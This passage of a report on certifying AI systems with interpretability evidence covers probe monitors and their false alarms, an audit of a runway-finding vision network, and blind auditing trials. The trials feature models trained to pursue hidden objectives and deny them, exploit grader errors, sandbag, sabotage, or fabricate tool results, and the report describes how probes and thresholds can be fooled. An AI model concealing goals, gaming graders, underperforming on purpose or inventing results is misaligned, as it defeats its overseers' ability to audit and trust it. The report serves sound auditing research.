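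All this suggests using dictionaries to identify possible faults, then testing for them by patching. It also means that certifiers shouldn't treat the absence of a worrying direction from the dictionary as evidence that the model is safe. Dictionaries may be more useful for a network with one narrow task, such as finding a runway, because the auditor knows roughly which directions should exist. For large language models, the fairest test is probably a blind trial in which one team plants a fault and another looks for it.

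### Several explanations for one network

An auditor can do all of this carefully and still arrive at one of many explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute this function, and found 85 that computed it perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, in terms of logical steps such as AND and OR.

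Larger networks in the same experiment had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues couldn't enumerate circuits in a realistic model. They suggest that having many explanations may not matter if people need an explanation only to predict or control the model.

Agreement between analysts matters more if somebody has to file the explanation with a regulator. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same software on the same model would file compatible statements. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices that analysts have to make, taking every option from published software, and converted each resulting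 circuit into a standard statement of which layers perform the task and how many components are involved.

Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, reached in 41% of the analyses, was that early layers were responsible for the behaviour, while the next most common, reached in 28%, was that late layers were. The choice of evaluation measure had the most influence, and holding it constant reduced disagreement to 59%. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers mattered, 27% of pairs disagreed.

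The study covers one small, old model and one task. Mahale also points out that the circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, so they contain real information. But the same problem has come up in ordinary research. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right and that their methods weren't comparable.

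A certificate should state the result of a specified experiment and leave out explanations of how the model works. Two analysts who would draw different diagrams of the model can both check the claim that "copying these activations changed the answer in at least 95% of pairs", but they might disagree about whether "early layers decide whether the line is isolated". Limiting certificates to experimental results makes them duller and provides less of the understanding that some advocates of interpretability hope for, but an assessor can defend them.

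### Five ways to evaluate a result

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating any interpretability result on five dimensions. Applied to the switch-position experiment, they would look roughly like this:

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the components the method ranks highest really affect the answer most? | Correlation between the method's scores and measured effects |
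| Completeness | In how many cases do the identified components matter? | Share of cases in which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive new random seeds, settings and wordings? | Agreement between repeated runs |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance lost without them, and kept with only them |
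| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help an engineer predict the assistant's answers? | Gain in correct predictions on new cases |

They advise reporting all five measures, because researchers tend to publish the ones on which their method does well. For example, an auditor who names the whole network as the mechanism gets perfect scores for necessity and sufficiency. Comparing the chosen components with random sets of the same size would expose this.

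Barez and colleagues admit that their pass marks may lack a theoretical basis and that measuring all five is expensive. For the substation certificate, most of the budget should probably go to causal validity and stability, because the claim is about what changes the answer, and a second team must be able to confirm it.

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed going further and rating individual claims. Researchers would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and software would estimate how well supported the claim is. If somebody refuted an assumption, the ratings of the claims that depend on it would fall, and people following those claims would get a warning. One precedent they cite is GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence.

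The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues say that nobody should trust such a system before testing it in practice. They intend the ratings only as suggestions for people to check. But a regulator could already require each certificate to list the methods and assumptions it depends on. If researchers later discredited one of them, the regulator would know which certificates to reopen.

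### Probes as run-time alarms

A probe needs only a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed, so an operator can run one on every output. For monitoring, it doesn't matter much whether the model uses the information that the probe detects, as long as the probe flags the right outputs. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model had a hidden dangerous behaviour that a trigger switched on. Researchers built a simple detector from pairs of statements such as "yes" and "no" in reply to "Are you doing something dangerous?" It identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, though they had built it without any examples of the trigger.

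In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported near-perfect results for deception, but later tests in new settings have been much less encouraging. Kumar's probe for instructed lies on the largest Gemma 3 model had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, three of five probes were perfect on familiar data, but the best reached only 0.722 on two new data sets combined. Most of the probes did well on the set that resembled their training data but badly on role-play.

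Some of this fragility comes from narrow training data. Kumar found that changes of style, such as answering like a pirate, reduced the performance of probes on the largest model to chance. After training on four styles, the probes averaged 0.983 on four others, although the researchers had asked for all of the lies in these tests.

Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini is a better guide to how alarms perform in products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini. They compared a simple linear probe, which averages its score over the whole input, with one that scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score.

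| Test on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long inputs missed | 99.13% | 3.03% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% |

The simple probe missed nearly all attacks in long inputs, probably because it averaged over so much harmless text that the few harmful words had little effect on the result. An operator who had tested it only on short inputs would not have discovered this problem.

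Even an alarm with good error rates can be hard to live with when the events it detects are rare. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. There are 10 harmful outputs a day, and the probe catches 9 or 10 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

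9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need more than 33 hours to review one day's alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to test about 30,000 harmless examples without a false alarm.

A substation assistant that gives 200 answers a day would produce two false alarms a day but, at the same rates, only about one real alarm every seven or eight weeks. Operators would see roughly a hundred false alarms before each real one, and by then they may have stopped paying attention.

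One remedy is to send flagged outputs to a slower, more accurate check. If that check kept 95% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 9 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain each day in the larger system. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, so the auditor should measure their combined error rates. Kramár and colleagues built a similar system, which uses the probe's result in clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. It made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

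The false-alarm rate can also change after certification. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while updating the underlying model. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 15,000 a day in the example above. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons, so an auditor who tracked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

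In Shire and Kim's first set of comparisons, resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to the target in all nine cases. But the stored set then needs protection, because a few prompts can determine the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the ten highest scores determine it. When they replaced 1% of the prompts with harmful ones that scored highly, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

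### Checks that a certificate should record

An auditor should first ask what the developer trained the model to pass, since a model trained against a check can come to pass it without having the property. The certificate should then record five checks:

- **Held-out data.** The auditor should state where the test cases came from and how they differ from those used to fit the probe or find the components. At least one group should differ in kind, such as much longer inputs or a different template.
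- **Random controls.** Next to each result, the certificate should give the score for a suitable random alternative: a probe trained on shuffled labels, a random set of components of the same size, or a partly random dictionary.
- **A causal test.** The auditor should record which activations changed, where the replacement values came from, and what happened to the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes a shift in the probability of the next word from a change in the text the model writes. An operator sees only the text, so a certificate about the assistant's answers needs evidence of the latter.
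- **Thresholds fixed in advance.** The auditor should date and file the pass marks, measures and exclusions before seeing any results. *What Would Falsify It?* also fixes the order in which researchers read their results and doesn't let success on one measure rescue failure on another.
- **Reproduction by a second team.** The second team should write its own code and choose its own test cases. For choices that the claim leaves open, it should try several reasonable settings and report how often the result holds.

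Mahale's rule for filing evidence could provide a pass mark for that last figure. Under the loosest version, at least 80% of reasonable analyses must lead to the same claim. If fewer do, the auditor should narrow the claim to specify the settings that matter, or leave it out of the certificate.

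## A worked audit of a small network: finding the runway

A network with one narrow task should be the easiest kind to audit. In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues tried auditing one that locates the four corners of a runway in an image from an approaching aircraft. A landing system can calculate the aircraft's position from those corners and the runway's known dimensions. The images are typically taken from several kilometres away, where the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. At that distance, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path.

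European guidance requires less than the researchers suggest when they call their result the first concrete piece of the internal evidence it demands. An assessor would also find several gaps in the evidence, though most look fairly easy to close.

### What aviation guidance asks for

DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, requires engineers to measure whether their tests exercise everything the software is supposed to do (requirements coverage) and all of its code (structural coverage). *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains why neither measure helps much with a neural network. The trained model takes the place of the low-level requirements, so engineers can't show that the tests cover them. Structural coverage is achievable but means little, because the code mostly multiplies and adds, and a single runway image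 would probably run nearly all of it, whatever the weights were.

Aviation authorities have therefore looked for other kinds of evidence, and one of their first examples was finding runways. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarises a report by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the company Daedalean on a runway detector. The report recommends verifying the data, the learning process and the finished model separately. For instance, the data should be traceable to their origins, and the training should be repeatable.

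EASA developed this approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. One of its many objectives is for applicants to build in monitoring during operation. The system should check that its inputs stay within the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the applicant guarantees performance. It should also check that its outputs stay within set performance limits and a set level of confidence.

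Valentin and colleagues read the concept paper generously when they cite it for a third kind of monitoring, which covers the network's internal picture of the situation. One objective does call for a system that builds its own "situation representation", but it doesn't require anyone to examine activations, and it belongs to a section on AI that works in a team with people. EASA defines a situation representation as the machine equivalent of situation awareness, meaning information about the environment, the system and the person using it, processed so that the system can anticipate what comes next. A network that finds corners in a single image has no information about the pilot and doesn't anticipate anything.

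The study fits better under EASA's objectives on explaining a model to its developers and to the authorities. EASA concedes that its assurance process may not reveal enough about the inner design of complex networks, so it asks applicants to document methods of explanation that help to detect remaining bias and rule out unintended behaviour. EASA's examples include finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network, which is close to what Valentin and colleagues did. But applicants may be able to satisfy the objective by explaining individual outputs, and EASA says the whole area is still being researched. An auditor could cite these objectives as a reason to look inside a network, but not as a requirement to do so.

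None of this is binding yet. EASA says the second issue of its concept paper is not definitive guidance, although it may refer to it in individual certification projects. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act, and published a draft third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period on the proposed specifications had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. For now, an applicant should agree with EASA which text applies before commissioning an audit.

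### How the network finds a corner

The network is a vision transformer, a design that cuts an image into patches and processes them together. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 256 patches. After the last layer, each patch p has a list **z**ₚ of 384 activations. For each corner of the runway, the network then multiplies these activations by 384 learned weights **w** to give every patch a score. It converts the scores into shares αₚ that sum to 1, and uses the shares to average the positions **c**ₚ of the patch centres:

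αₚ = exp(**w** · **z**ₚ) / (sum of exp(**w** · **z**) over all patches)

corner = α₁**c**₁ + α₂**c**₂ + … + α₂₅₆**c**₂₅₆

If a patch centred on pixel 105 has a share of 75% and its neighbour, centred on pixel 119, has 25%, the network places the corner at pixel 108.5.

This last step has only about 1,500 weights for all four corners, because Valentin and colleagues deliberately kept it small. A step that simple can't do much computation, so the network must do nearly all the work of finding the runway earlier, and the results must be in the patch activations. A network with a more complicated final stage would be harder to examine this way, and few vendors will have designed their networks with an auditor in mind.

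The researchers trained the network on LARDv2, a collection of images from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. None of the four sources is a camera on a real aircraft. *LARD* (2023), which introduced the first version of the collection, noted that little research had been published on finding runways with deep learning.

Two simplifications affect what the audit covers. The researchers assumed that another system had already found the runway and cropped the image around it. Also, about 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, so the researchers marked which runway the network should locate by painting a small block in the top-left patch, coloured red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre.

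### Separating content from style

Valentin and colleagues used dictionary learning to describe each patch's activations with at most eight directions out of a set of 512. To find the directions, they recorded the activations of the four patches that most influenced the corners in each of 47,472 test images, along with a list of activations for each whole image. Eight directions explained over 90% of the variation in activations selected this way. The researchers report no such figure for ordinary background patches, which are far more numerous.

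The researchers next decided which directions ought to matter. The four image sources show the same task in different visual styles, so a direction that responds to the runway itself should be active about equally often in all four. The researchers scored each direction by dividing the standard deviation of its four activation rates by their mean. A direction active in 2.0%, 2.2%, 1.8% and 2.0% of patches would score 0.07, while one active in 6%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5% would score 1.16, probably because it responds to something peculiar to the first source. The researchers labelled the lower-scoring half of the directions "content" and the other half "style".

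This rule doesn't use the network's accuracy, so a direction can't qualify as content just because it helps the network fit its training data. The researchers also looked at the patches that most strongly activated some of the directions. Content directions responded to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, while style directions responded to rendering artefacts and textures in the surroundings. But they show only four directions of each kind, from a set they call "slightly curated". Korznikov and colleagues also found that even partly random dictionaries produce directions that people can name. A fairer check would be to show reviewers 50 randomly chosen, unlabelled directions and count how often their judgements match the rule's.

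Because the cut is at the median, half of the directions count as content whatever the network has learned. Even a network that tracked only haze and colour would have 256 content directions. An assessor should at least ask how the results change when the cut moves, for example so that only 30% of directions count as content.

A more serious problem is that the rule measures consistency, not relevance. Valentin and colleagues give the example of clear skies. If all four sources have them, the rule would count a direction that responds to clear sky as content, and the audit would give no warning that the network might fail under cloud. Closing this gap would require images with more varied weather and light, including some from real cameras.

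It would also help to write down, before training, which features a runway finder should use, and then check whether the dictionary contains a direction for each. Valentin and colleagues list such a specification among the steps towards certification. The specification would restore a little of the traceability that networks lack, since a reviewer could follow a requirement such as "uses the threshold markings" to particular directions, and then to a test.

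### How much the output relies on content

To measure how much the final step relies on each direction **d**, the researchers calculated

score = ‖**Wd**‖ × (average of |x|)

where **W** contains the weights of the final step for all four corners and x is the amount of the direction present in a patch. The first factor is large if the final step is sensitive to the direction. The second is large if the direction is often or strongly active. The content directions' share of the total score is the network's reliance on content.

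The researchers compared two versions of the network, training each five times. One started from DINOv2, a general image model already trained on about 142 million images. The other started from random weights and trained on the runway images for twice as long.

| Average of five training runs | Started from DINOv2 | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on content | 82% | 80% |
| Mean error on training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
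| Mean error on test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Median error on test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |

The two versions were almost equally accurate on their training images, but the one that started from random weights did much worse on new images. An assessor would want an internal audit to reveal this kind of difference without needing a test set. Yet the two versions' reliance scores differ by only two percentage points, while scores for the same version varied by about five points between training runs. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't explain the gap in performance. They suggest that both versions do reasonably well because they focus on content. That may be true, but the study includes no network that does badly because it relies on style.

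The 82% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If reliance were spread evenly over the directions, the figure would be 50%, but an untrained network might well score higher, because the score tends to be higher for directions that are often active, and a direction that is active everywhere is likely to qualify as content. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights would provide the baseline.

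The four image sources offer a better test of whether the score is useful. An auditor could train networks on three of the sources, calculate their reliance scores, and measure their errors on the fourth. Repeating this for each source, with several designs and several runs of each, would mean training a small network a few dozen times. If networks with higher scores lost less accuracy on the unfamiliar source, a high score would be evidence of generalisation. The auditor could also plant a fault, such as a faint mark beside one corner of the runway in images from one source. A network that learned to use the mark should get a lower score. If it didn't, the score would be of little use for finding shortcuts.

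The formula can overstate or understate a direction's effect on the corner. The shares αₚ depend only on differences between the patches' scores, so a direction that adds the same amount to every patch has no effect on the corner. It can still have a high reliance score, because the formula uses the average amount. Conversely, a style direction that is rarely active might have a tiny reliance score but a large effect in a few images. Suppose a bright road activates one and shifts 2% of the total share to a patch 150 pixels away. The estimated corner moves by 3 pixels, which is enough to put the aircraft's position out by hundreds of metres. An assessor therefore can't treat 18% reliance on style as a margin of safety, because it may be harmless in nearly every approach but dangerous in a few.

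An applicant would find it awkward to choose between the two versions. The more accurate one is built on another developer's model, and EASA's concept paper has extra objectives for reused models. Under these, the applicant should analyse the unneeded functions of an off-the-shelf model and prepare to deactivate them. It's hard to see how anyone would do that for a general image model, whose unneeded functions presumably include recognising dogs and furniture. The other version has a simpler history but is worse at finding runways. The reliance scores give no reason to prefer either version.

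### A monitor that rejects images

The second half of the study uses the directions to build a monitor. It is meant to reject any image in which the network has failed to detect the features it needs, even if the image looks normal and produces a confident answer. Valentin and colleagues call such an image *out of model scope*.

The monitor combines the activations of all the patches into one list, giving more weight to patches that influence the corners. It describes this list with at most eight directions and records only whether each direction is active (aⱼ = 1) or not (aⱼ = 0). It then calculates the probability that the image is usable:

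P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂))

The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore leans towards rejection by default, and an active direction can only count in favour of accepting. If b were −3 and each useful direction had a β of 1.2, an image with one of them active would have a probability of 14%, and an image with four would have 86%. A penalty on the sum of the β values set most of them to zero. At the penalty strength the researchers chose as an illustration, about 34 of the 512 directions remained.

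An engineer can read this monitor line by line. When it rejects an image, an investigator can see which expected features were missing. As Valentin and colleagues point out, monitors that only measure how unusual an image is don't provide this information.

The monitor separated usable from unusable images with an AUROC of 0.96, but the researchers made the unusable images by cropping the originals so that all four corners of the runway fell outside the frame. The result therefore mostly shows whether the monitor detects when the previous stage has pointed the network at the wrong part of the view. This is worth checking, but a much simpler detector might catch the same error just as well, and the researchers did not compare the monitor with one.

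The usable images are a bigger problem because they were the whole standard test set, including the images on which the network did badly. Valentin and colleagues attribute the high mean error partly to runways that are heavily hidden or partly out of frame. A monitor should reject such images, but the researchers fitted it to accept them. An auditor could fix this with existing data by labelling each image according to the size of the network's error, say above or below two pixels, then refitting the monitor and reporting what share of the bad answers it rejects. The result would probably be well below 0.96, since a half-hidden runway still activates some of the right directions.

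Even on the easy cases, an AUROC of 0.96 may not be enough. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the pilot's 0.95 minimum, a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of usable images would catch only about 56% of the unusable ones. Catching 99% would mean rejecting about 44% of usable images. Combining several successive frames could improve on this, but an auditor would have to measure the improvement, because successive frames resemble each other and the monitor will tend to repeat its mistakes.

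Seven or eight of the directions the monitor uses, about 22%, are style directions. Since a direction can only count in favour of accepting an image, the look of a particular simulator can help get it accepted. An applicant could exclude style directions from the monitor and measure how much performance it loses.

The researchers also fitted the dictionary and the monitor on images from the test set. They held back 30% of the images to score the monitor, but they had already used the runway images among them to fit the dictionary. EASA's concept paper reserves test data for verification. With so many images, the overlap may not have changed the result much, but fitting both the dictionary and the monitor on training images would remove the doubt.

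### The missing causal test

Valentin and colleagues did not change a direction to see how the corners would move, and they leave that experiment for future work. They calculate the reliance score from the weights of the final step and the average activations, so it only indicates what should matter. The problem with uniform directions shows how such a calculation can go wrong.

The simplest version of the experiment would be quick. An auditor would take the activations from an ordinary test image, replace the amounts of all the style directions with those of an image from a different source, and rerun the final step. The result would be in pixels, so the auditor could compare it with the two-pixel tolerance. A certificate could then state, for example, that swapping the style directions moved no corner by more than half a pixel in at least 99% of test approaches. That would mean much more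 to an aviation engineer than "82% reliance on content".

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on a network that recognises types of aircraft in photographs. Sharma suppressed selected features inside the network and measured the change in its scores and confidence, and also blurred patches of the image to test the same features from outside. The results suggest that some features affect recognition, but that single features can respond to several unrelated things and indicate only roughly where in the image they apply. This imprecision would be a bigger problem for a runway finder, which has to be accurate to a pixel or two. Sharma's network has no safety role, but it is a convolutional network, an older and very common design that Valentin and colleagues avoided because they consider its activations too entangled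 to analyse directly. Operators with convolutional networks may therefore not have to replace them before an audit.

Changing directions just before the final step shows how the network uses them there, but not what made them active. A "runway edge" direction might respond to any long pale strip, including a motorway. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an explanation of a vision model should be testable through controlled experiments. Here, those experiments should start with the image. A simulator can render the same approach twice, with and without haze, or with and without the threshold markings. The auditor can then check whether the right directions respond and whether the corners stay where they should.

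If a network locates the wrong one of two parallel runways, every content direction may be active and the monitor will not detect the error. An auditor could use the coloured blocks to investigate this serious hazard. The researchers excluded the patch with the block from their analysis so that no direction would represent the block itself, but the choice of runway must still reach the other patches for the network to act on it. The auditor could take an image with two runways in view, change the block from red to blue, and copy activations from one version to the other to find which ones carry the choice. The auditor could then test whether glare or an unusual layout can corrupt it.

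### Using the method on other embedded networks

The content rule works for runways because the style of an image never changes where the corners are. It would transfer poorly to a solar forecaster. Summer and winter would be a poor choice of "sources", because the season affects how much power the panels produce and a good forecaster should respond to it. Images from two satellites would be a better choice, because the weather is the same whichever satellite observes it.

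Inspection networks look more promising. EASA's concept paper includes a use case on finding damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images of aircraft parts, and the same kind of network could inspect rails or pipework. A direction that responds to cracks should be active when any of these images shows one, because the defect is the same whichever instrument recorded it.

But the rule compares how often a direction is active in each source, and for a crack direction that depends on how common cracks are. If one depot has older rails, the crack direction will be active more often in its images, and the rule may label it as style. The runway study largely avoids this problem because every image shows a runway. For inspection images, the auditor should calculate the rates separately for damaged and undamaged parts before comparing sources. This requires reliable labels and enough damaged examples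 from each source. If the defect is rare, getting enough examples may be the hardest part of the audit.

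## Auditing a language model for hidden faults

An auditor can check a runway finder against a list of what it ought to look at, but nobody can write a comparable list for a language model that advises operators. The fault an assessor probably fears most, a hidden objective, may also not show up in any test. Before relying on an audit that found nothing, an assessor needs to know how often auditors find a fault when there is one.

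Researchers use blind trials to measure how well audits find hidden faults. One team trains a fault into a model and often trains the model to deny having it. Other teams, which aren't told what the fault is, try to find it within a time limit and with different kinds of access to the model. Because the first team knows what the fault is, the trial gives a detection rate, which an audit of a commercial model can't. If the first team includes some models without a planted fault, the trial also gives a false-alarm rate.

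### Anthropic's 2025 trial

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic established the approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to score well with the automated grader that developers use in training, even where the grader is mistaken. The model learned about the grader's supposed mistakes from fabricated research documents in its training data. It developed dozens of odd habits that exploited those mistakes, and it concealed the reason for them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model identified the objective.

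The interpretability tools' contribution is harder to determine. Seth and Sankarapu cite the trial as evidence for such tools because the teams that had them clearly outperformed a team that didn't. But that team also couldn't see the training data, and access to the data may have mattered more than the tools.

Later experiments on the same faulty model partly separate the two. In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Anthropic had also used this trial to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability. Both the interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success.

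These two tools may have done much the same job, with the dictionary serving mostly as an indirect way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the 2025 agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the faulty model's own data, which included the fabricated documents, but failed with one trained on other data.

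In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents a new tool, trained only on generic data, that describes activations in words. Without access to the audited model's training data, agents found the objective 12–15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. When agents could search just the part of the training data that held the fabricated documents, searching alone worked well and the tool added nothing. When they could search all of the data, they mostly looked in the wrong part, and the tool helped again.

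For this fault, searching the right data was the best method, and looking inside the model was a partial substitute. Most utilities will need to look inside the model, because developers of closed models seldom let customers search their training data. The 12–15% figure is probably the closest to a utility's situation, and at that rate about six audits in seven would miss the objective. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a stronger model might do better. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mainly helped them see what the habits had in common, which an operator may care about less than the habits themselves.

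### Describing activations in words

The tool is called a natural language autoencoder, and it consists of two modified copies of the model under audit. The first copy receives a list of activations **h** and writes a short description of it. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations as **ĥ**. Training adjusts both copies to make the error

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

as small as possible. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. If the second copy can rebuild the activations from the description, then the description presumably contains information that was in them.

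This training does not require the description to be true, and false claims are common. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims which recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Auditors are usually more interested in claims about the model's reasons. There is nothing to check those claims against, so Anthropic's researchers try to confirm them by another method.

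Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that resemble an auditor's work. In one, they gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark next to each right answer, then one with the mark next to a wrong answer. They checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions revealed if the mark had caused the model's mistake. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the autoencoder helped much on this test. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several tools of this kind were no better than a plain transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor who needs to know whether a model relies on part of a prompt should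 therefore change that part and observe the model's behaviour.

Another of their tests is closer to control-room work. They gave the model clerical tasks, such as checking a status, that it couldn't complete because a necessary software tool was broken. In some cases the model invented a result without saying so. Descriptions of its activations sometimes included words such as "fake" or "mock", which suggests that the model internally represented the result as invented. A substation assistant that made up a switch position when its data feed failed would be dangerous, and an internal check might catch it. However, the results varied a lot between training runs. A utility could also catch the fault by comparing the assistant's answers with the data feed's log.

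The computation required is a further obstacle to using these descriptions in a certificate. Training the tool for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 24 chip-days, while in Seth and Sankarapu's example a verifier has one chip-day in total. Once trained, the tool writes about 500 tokens for each position it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens.

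### Detection rates and false alarms

The 2025 trial had one model, and every team knew or could guess that something was wrong with it. Real auditors don't have that hint, so trials that include clean models are more informative. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, with models that deliberately underperformed in tests. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit, using only the models' outputs, on models trained to sabotage the company's work. AuditBench has no clean models but covers many more faults.

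| Trial | Models | Faults found from outputs | Faults found with internal tools | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, without training data | 1 faulty | Under 3% of attempts | 12–15% with descriptions in words, under 3% with other tools | No clean models |
| Taylor and colleagues | 2 faulty, 3 clean | Not measured separately | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3, later 2 of 3 |
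| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 faulty, 2 clean | 3 of 3 | Not used | None |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 faulty | 35.5% of attempts by chat, 58.0% with the best extra tool | 46.9% where internal tools helped most (40.2% by chat on the same models) | No clean models |

The two trials with clean models had opposite results, largely because of how hard the team that planted the faults tried to hide them. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to hide anything. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 conversations generated by an automated agent, classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but this evidence was lost among thousands of other conversations, many with milder misbehaviour. The human found it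 by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An assessor who receives an automated audit of a control-room assistant should probably do the same and not rely on the averages.

Taylor and colleagues made the task much harder. Their faulty models imitated the mistakes of a weaker model, so the poor answers looked natural. Two of the clean models had harmless but strange habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could use probes as well as prompts. They flagged all three clean models, missed one of the faulty ones, and wrote that only this faulty model should be deployed.

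The third clean model was a copy of the model the auditors had as a trusted reference, padded with extra layers that did nothing. They were 95% confident that it was underperforming on purpose. (The rules didn't let them work out which model each had started from.)

The auditors would have reached somewhat better conclusions if they had trusted the probes. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the faulty models on many tasks. But they also responded to the double negatives, and the auditors had no good way to tell which flags were correct.

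In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. This helped them identify the faulty model they had missed and clear one clean model, but they now wrongly cleared the other faulty model, so they still got three of the five wrong. Training was better at removing the fault than at detecting it. A single correct example of a task restored either faulty model's full performance, though it sometimes improved the clean models too. This requires only fine-tuning access, not access to activations. If a utility suspects that a model is performing below its ability, it may do better to have the vendor train the model on a correct example and then audit the new weights.

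AuditBench tests more broadly whether internal tools help. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeds if any of them is right, which is a lenient standard. The most successful tool used only the model's outputs. A second model wrote varied opening texts for the audited model to continue. Internal tools helped on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively weak training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

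The agent was part of the problem because it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In one case, a dictionary pointed to the right kind of programming task, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the fault. Another tool adjusted activations to make the model more honest. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads and cut its success rate to 22.3%. Skilled people might use the same tools better, so AuditBench is stronger evidence against automated audits with internal tools than against the tools themselves. It still suggests that a regulator shouldn't assume white-box access improves an audit.

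### Models that recognise a test

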